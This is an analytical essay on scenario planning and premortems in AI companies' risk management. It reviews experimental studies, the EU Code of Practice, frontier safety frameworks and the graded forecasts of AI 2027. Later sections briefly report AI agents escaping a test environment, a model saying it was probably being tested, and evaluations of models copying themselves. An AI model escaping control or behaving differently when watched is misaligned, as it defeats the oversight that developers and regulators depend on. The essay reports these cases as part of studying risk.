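Scenario planners usually ask for plausible futures because they fear that thinking about probability ties people too closely to the past. In the standard matrix method, participants choose the two most extreme outcomes they find plausible for each driving force. This broadens their thinking only if they answer differently when asked what is plausible than when asked what is probable.

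In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues tested this online with 264 native English speakers who had degrees or equivalent qualifications. After a short training session, participants studied diagrams, some simple and some complex, of causes leading to two outcomes: monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median British house price. They saw the August 2021 figures (2,989 deaths and £264,244), then gave a high and a low value for a date six months or a year later. One group gave "probable" values, another "plausible" ones and another "surprising" ones.

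The main measure was the distance between the high and low values. These are the averages:

| Wording | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 5,123 | 5,172 | £66,413 | £85,378 |
| Plausible | 4,032 | 10,739 | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Surprising | 39,935 | 10,120 | £174,251 | £212,619 |

"Surprising" produced wider ranges than "plausible" for both topics. The effect size was 0.66 for house prices, meaning that the two averages were about two-thirds of a standard deviation apart, and 0.29 for deaths. Compared with "probable", the effect sizes were 0.85 for house prices and 0.33 for deaths. The complexity of the diagram made no significant difference.

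The result for deaths is much less secure than the one for house prices. The average of 39,935 has a standard deviation of 124,269, so a few enormous answers probably account for much of it. With the complex diagram, the "surprising" range was slightly narrower than the "plausible" one. The reported p-value of 0.030 for the overall difference between the two wordings is one-sided, meaning the test looked for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

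Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people treat "plausible" and "probable" much alike. The plausible and probable ranges people gave for deaths did not differ significantly (effect size 0.19), but for house prices the plausible range was somewhat wider (effect size 0.27, one-sided p = 0.039). The researchers had planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed a small one. The word "plausible" seems to have widened people's ranges only slightly, if at all.

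The participants also rated how well 11 statements, such as "likely to happen", fitted the word they had been given. Those given "surprising" grouped the statements about probability and plausibility together as its opposite. Those given "plausible" mostly distinguished a likely event from one that follows from a compelling story. So some people can tell probability and plausibility apart and still choose similar numbers, perhaps because they judge both by past experience.

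This is a problem for the matrix method, and for Koessler and Schuett's advice, because an AI company may believe it is exploring extremes when its staff are describing slight variations on the present. If staff are asked for a "plausible" time for a rival to match their new model, they may pick the time it took last year. They might say two weeks if asked for a surprising time, and the company could then check whether its safety plan would still work.

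But the experiment's question, as Derbyshire and colleagues quote it, was for "a plausible high value", or a low one, whereas scenario planners using the standard method ask for the most extreme value that is still plausible. The word "extreme" might widen the answers by itself, and the experiment cannot rule this out.

More extreme answers are not necessarily better either. Derbyshire and colleagues didn't compare the answers with what later happened, and a range from zero deaths to the whole population would always contain the truth but wouldn't help anyone prepare. The study also gave participants the causes and asked them only for numbers. Planners can use a higher death toll to test whether a hospital has enough beds, but not to find a cause of death that the diagram leaves out. For an AI company, the wording "surprising" may therefore be more useful for testing known safeguards than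 for discovering new failure modes.

### Imagining that a plan has failed

The premortem is a simpler exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has failed badly, and each member privately writes down reasons why. The members then share their reasons and improve the plan. As in the fishbone method, they reason backward from a bad outcome, but the outcome can be as vague as "the project failed".

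Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, popularised the premortem by claiming that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. The claim rests on a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, they found that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. They did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones may have been serious or trivial.

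Other researchers measured confidence in plans. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who considered a university's plan for handling a security breach. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, with an effect size of 0.81.

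Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident in the plan to begin with. The students might have lost as much confidence in an excellent plan, and neither study compared the change in confidence with how well a plan later worked.

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* came much closer to testing risk identification itself. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in randomly assigned teams of four to six, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. They had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had occurred. A panel scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique each team had used.

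The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both, and were better at finding the problems that had surprised the original project team. This is good evidence that the way people imagine failure can affect what they find, but it comes from one historical case with between 17 and 25 teams. The experiment compared premortems with brainstorming, so it doesn't show how a premortem would compare with a scenario matrix, or whether a matrix would also beat brainstorming. The panel's criteria may also have excluded real dangers that sounded implausible.

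Records from real projects count more risks but offer weaker comparisons. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), by a group of contractors at American nuclear sites, covers 39 premortems that identified 1,232 risks, or about 32 per session, which typically lasted three hours. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 74% came from premortems and 26% from later reviews. The contractors take this as a sign of great success, but the premortems came first, so they were credited with every obvious risk and the later reviews could add only what remained. The reviews still found 112 more risks, with a similar proportion of serious ones, which is a good reason not to rely on a premortem alone.

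Finding risks doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed 68 people in ten teams that held premortems early in a year-long project. On average, each team identified 17.8 reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent failure. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, yet surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs.

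Premortems may also work by giving people permission to share what they already know, even without helping them imagine new risks. In a military project that Klein describes, a team member who had been silent said during the premortem that an algorithm would not run well on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. An AI company might benefit in the same way if a premortem prompts an engineer to mention that nobody monitors a model between shifts.

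### From these tasks to teams at AI companies

Unlike students judging an imaginary security breach, staff at an AI company might delay a manager's launch by raising a risk, and they may own shares in the company. A premortem could help them more than it helped the students, because they have more to keep quiet about. It could also help them less, because pretending for an hour that the launch has failed does not remove the pressure. The experts in Phadnis and colleagues' study were closer to real decision-makers, but they were not accountable for their recommendations and used the scenarios only once.

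The tasks were also short and already well defined. Derbyshire and colleagues' participants worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a full scenario exercise can last several days and involves choosing the driving forces as a group. Group discussion might correct one person's exaggerated story or spread it to everyone. Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between groups and individuals who did premortems, but with only 43 students, they could have missed a difference.

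Derbyshire and colleagues estimate that a proper test of the whole method would need several hundred knowledgeable participants in equivalent teams, working on an exercise relevant to them. No single AI company is likely to spare that many safety specialists. A smaller trial could be modelled on the torpedo experiment. Researchers could plant faults in the safety plan for a fictional model, then give some teams a scenario matrix and others a premortem or a checklist, with the same amount of time for each. Judges who did not know which method each team had used could then count the planted faults each team found, along with any real ones the researchers had overlooked. The overlooked faults would be better evidence about unprecedented risks, because somebody would already have imagined the planted ones, but there might be too few of them to compare the methods.

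## How AI developers use scenarios and how published scenarios have fared

### What the EU expects of developers

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are roughly those large enough to spread through society. The Act is vague about how to do this, so the European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill in the details (CSET, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support at the time, while Meta said it would not sign.

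Under Commitment 2 of the Code, a company first identifies the systemic risks of its model and then develops scenarios for each one. The Future of Life Institute has an online copy of the relevant part, the *Safety & Security Chapter*. In the first step, set out in Measure 2.1, the company lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using evidence such as past incidents and near misses, and works out which of them its model poses. It must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

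Measure 2.2, a single sentence, requires "appropriate" scenarios for each identified risk. The company judges how many it needs and how detailed they should be, so it could argue that either one paragraph or fifty pages about loss of control was appropriate. The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario only as one in which such a risk "might materialise". Under Measure 3.3, the company then builds on its scenarios to model each risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. Neither measure specifies who should write the scenarios or how.

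These are risk scenarios, which are narrower than most of what Koessler and Schuett recommended. They also come after the list of risks, so they can show how a listed risk would come about but are unlikely to add a new one. The Code leaves some room for broader work, since companies may use forecasts of general trends, such as in computing power, and must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour when they test their models. But it does not require companies to imagine how their market or the political situation might change.

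A company's scenario analysis can also reduce its obligations. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one if the company foresees no materially different scenario for it, it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and nothing else suggests a greater risk. The company then doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report on the model. This gives the company a reason not to look for new scenarios, although the benchmark condition keeps it from claiming the exemption for a clearly more capable model.

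Even without the exemption, companies publish only summaries, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this for limiting public scrutiny. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, receives fuller documents, so regulators may see scenarios that outside researchers cannot check.

### What developers publish

Outsiders can at least read the companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), giving firm commitments more credit than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored risk identification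 first, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

The median score for risk identification was 16%. Cohere, Microsoft and Naver had the lowest score, 7%, and OpenAI the highest, 32%. Most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors, since a company that matched the best published practice on every criterion would have scored 47%.

Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or the causal steps leading to a harm. Meta scored 41% on risk modelling and xAI scored 31%, the two highest results. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its modelled risks were.

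Scores for finding new kinds of risk were almost all zero. Amazon and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, indicate that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, may reveal new risks. NVIDIA mentions testing for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve companies describes a process for finding them. This is probably the most worrying result for risk identification, because a company that checks only for familiar dangers will miss others. Ten of the twelve also scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the company, such as attackers becoming more skilled. Exploratory scenarios would suit both tasks, but the frameworks show little sign of them.

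Cohere's framework illustrates what can happen without scenarios. It leaves out the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, partly because studies of this risk often lack "clear theoretical threat models". A threat model describes how a harm could come about, and scenario exercises are meant to produce such descriptions. Cohere may be right that the existing studies are weak, but a company that excludes a risk for lack of a good description, without trying to write one, is unlikely to find out whether the risk matters.

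OpenAI and Anthropic had planned for at least one change in the market. Their frameworks let them consider competitors' practices when judging whether their own safeguards are adequate. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic would add little to the total risk by lowering its own. Koessler and Schuett hoped that market scenarios would reveal risks, but this one serves as a reason to relax a safeguard. A fuller scenario would include what happens once every company has reasoned this way.

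These scores are based on published documents, not on what companies do internally. A company may run excellent scenario workshops and publish nothing about them, or it may break the commitments it publishes. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. Companies also earn points for having a process, regardless of its quality. The scorers were not entirely independent, because they worked at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was lead author on the paper that supplied the criteria. They did publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

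Some of the frameworks have since changed. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026, so its 26% score for risk identification applies to the old one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) found a related weakness in the 2025 frameworks. Many focused on what a model can do and paid less systematic attention to how people deploy it and which tools they connect it to.

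### A developer's scenario from hazard to harm

One of Meta's scenarios shows what the better frameworks contain. The hazard is a model that can carry out complex hacking tasks as reliably as a professional. Someone uses it against a large company that keeps its software up to date and follows best practice in security. The model breaks in, finds sensitive data and extends its access without human help. The harm is that the attacker steals the company's most valuable intellectual property or holds its systems to ransom, either very quickly or for much less than such an attack would cost on the black market.

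Meta's scenario is specific enough to guide testing. Meta can measure whether a model performs at a professional level on hacking exercises, and the comparison with black market prices helps to separate a new danger from what criminals can already buy. But the scenario begins after someone has obtained the model, so it doesn't cover how they got it, whether they had to get past any of Meta's safeguards, or who might have noticed. It therefore helps Meta decide when a model has become dangerous, but not which of Meta's own defences would fail.

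Meta also starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and looks for paths that could lead to them. Like the fishbone method, this can uncover new paths to those outcomes, but not outcomes missing from the list.

Ziosi and colleagues see more of a role for scenario analysis in reasoning forward from an event to identify its consequences, by extrapolating trends over the short term and imagining credible futures over the long term. They cite as an example British government scenarios that range from the gradual adoption of AI to global catastrophe. They stress that such work is very uncertain, especially because developers assess a model early, while many harms appear only after other companies have built it into their products.

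The alternative is to learn from past incidents, but databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports and may contain the events that attracted the most attention instead of the most likely or serious ones. They also contain no unprecedented events. Ziosi and colleagues include how to identify such events systematically in their list of open problems, for which they deliberately propose no solutions.

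### *AI 2027* and its grades

The best-known AI scenario of recent years, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came from outside the AI companies, though Daniel Kokotajlo had previously worked at OpenAI. Published in April 2025, it describes month by month how AI might progress from assistants that struggle with everyday tasks to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The team drew on trends, war games and expert feedback, and wrote two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

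*AI 2027* presents each period as a continuation of the one before, and does not use driving forces or a matrix. The first version was discarded and the scenario was rewritten from scratch. Unlike most scenario planning, its stated goal was "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to grade it on whether it comes true, although that would be a poor test of a scenario matrix.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their predictions with what had happened. For each measure, they worked out how fast reality was moving relative to the story. On average, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75% with data up to July. Some of the individual results, with a later revenue figure from Benjamin Todd, whose scoring comes below, were:

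| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Largest company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

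Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category so that these seven would not dominate the result. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% instead. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

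In *AI 2027*, AI advances from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down.

This resembles the warning system that Koessler and Schuett described, and it worked only because the story contained dates and quantities. But the warnings kept changing. During 2025, the team pushed back its forecast for full coding automation. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had moved the date closer in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, with Kokotajlo's median going from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that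 actual progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

A larger revision came in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. If this estimate is right, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A developer that had relaxed in February because reality was behind the scenario would have had to change its plans within nine months.

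### Is it speculation?

*AI 2027* can be criticized as speculation presented as research, and Kokotajlo and colleagues partly accept this. They call the scenario their best guess and one of many possible futures, and say they made it concrete because claims about the future are often too vague. They also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They therefore expected reality to move more slowly than the story, so progress at less than 100% of the scenario's pace does not necessarily mean the forecast failed.

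A forecast can be called speculative and still be right. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, called Eric Schmidt's 2025 forecast about progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

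Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. However, he takes his figure for its overall pace, 70–90%, from *AI 2027*'s own August update, so the figure is not independent confirmation.

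The objection is stronger against the parts of *AI 2027* that matter most for safety. The grades cover benchmarks, revenue, computing power, and descriptions of AI products and the industry. They don't show what goals a superintelligent system would have or whether it would turn against people, both of which Lifland discussed in AXRP's podcast episode *50* (2026). Forecasters may predict the pace of AI progress correctly and still misjudge how AI fails.

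A scenario can be accurate on one subject and not on another. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the period up to 2026. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the scenario's technical forecasts held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. The essay *Situational Awareness*, which forecast AGI by 2027, has a similar weakness. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), and four as open or too early to grade.

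This is a problem for Koessler and Schuett's version of the technique, since many of its driving forces are political or commercial. It may also be a reason to use several scenarios. If nobody can predict whether companies will keep publishing their models, a developer should prepare for both outcomes.

### What has become of the three emergencies

Koessler and Schuett suggested three worst cases for emergency planning: a leaked model, tests that reveal high situational awareness, and a model that "escapes" to the internet. All three have happened in some form. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, a few months before their paper came out. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it was probably being tested. In 2026, AI agents got out of a test environment and reached outside systems.

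Real events have since matched all three scenarios, but this is weak evidence for scenario analysis. A similar leak had already happened before the paper appeared. Escape was also a familiar worry, and Koessler and Schuett mention that OpenAI and Anthropic had already let outside evaluators test whether GPT-4 and Claude could copy themselves and acquire resources. The three scenarios were illustrations for a workshop, not the results of one. They were also broad enough for quite mild events to count, such as a model remarking on a test, which does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone.

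A similar problem affects the successes of *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in a survey was a 40% score on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The survey was also fairly close on several other benchmarks, though it underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. People could therefore forecast technical progress well without writing a story. To show that the story helped, *AI 2027* would have to do better than such forecasts on the same questions. Both *AI 2027* and the survey were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified.

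Misses are also easy to overlook because people remember scenarios that resemble the news and rarely go back to the ones that don't. Grading every prediction, as Lifland and Kokotajlo tried to do, partly corrects this but leaves out scenarios that nobody thought worth grading. A fair hit rate would require a complete list of a group's scenarios, fixed in advance, with clear rules for what counts as a hit. AI companies have not published such lists.

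Even a perfect hit rate would not show whether a scenario had helped a developer. A better test of the leak scenario would be whether companies that rehearsed it found weaknesses that others missed. Under the Code of Practice, companies should keep a register of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights, and they normally have five days to report a theft after learning of it. A rehearsal could reveal a copy missing from the register, or that nobody knows who should contact the regulator. The company could fix both problems even if nobody ever tries to steal its model.
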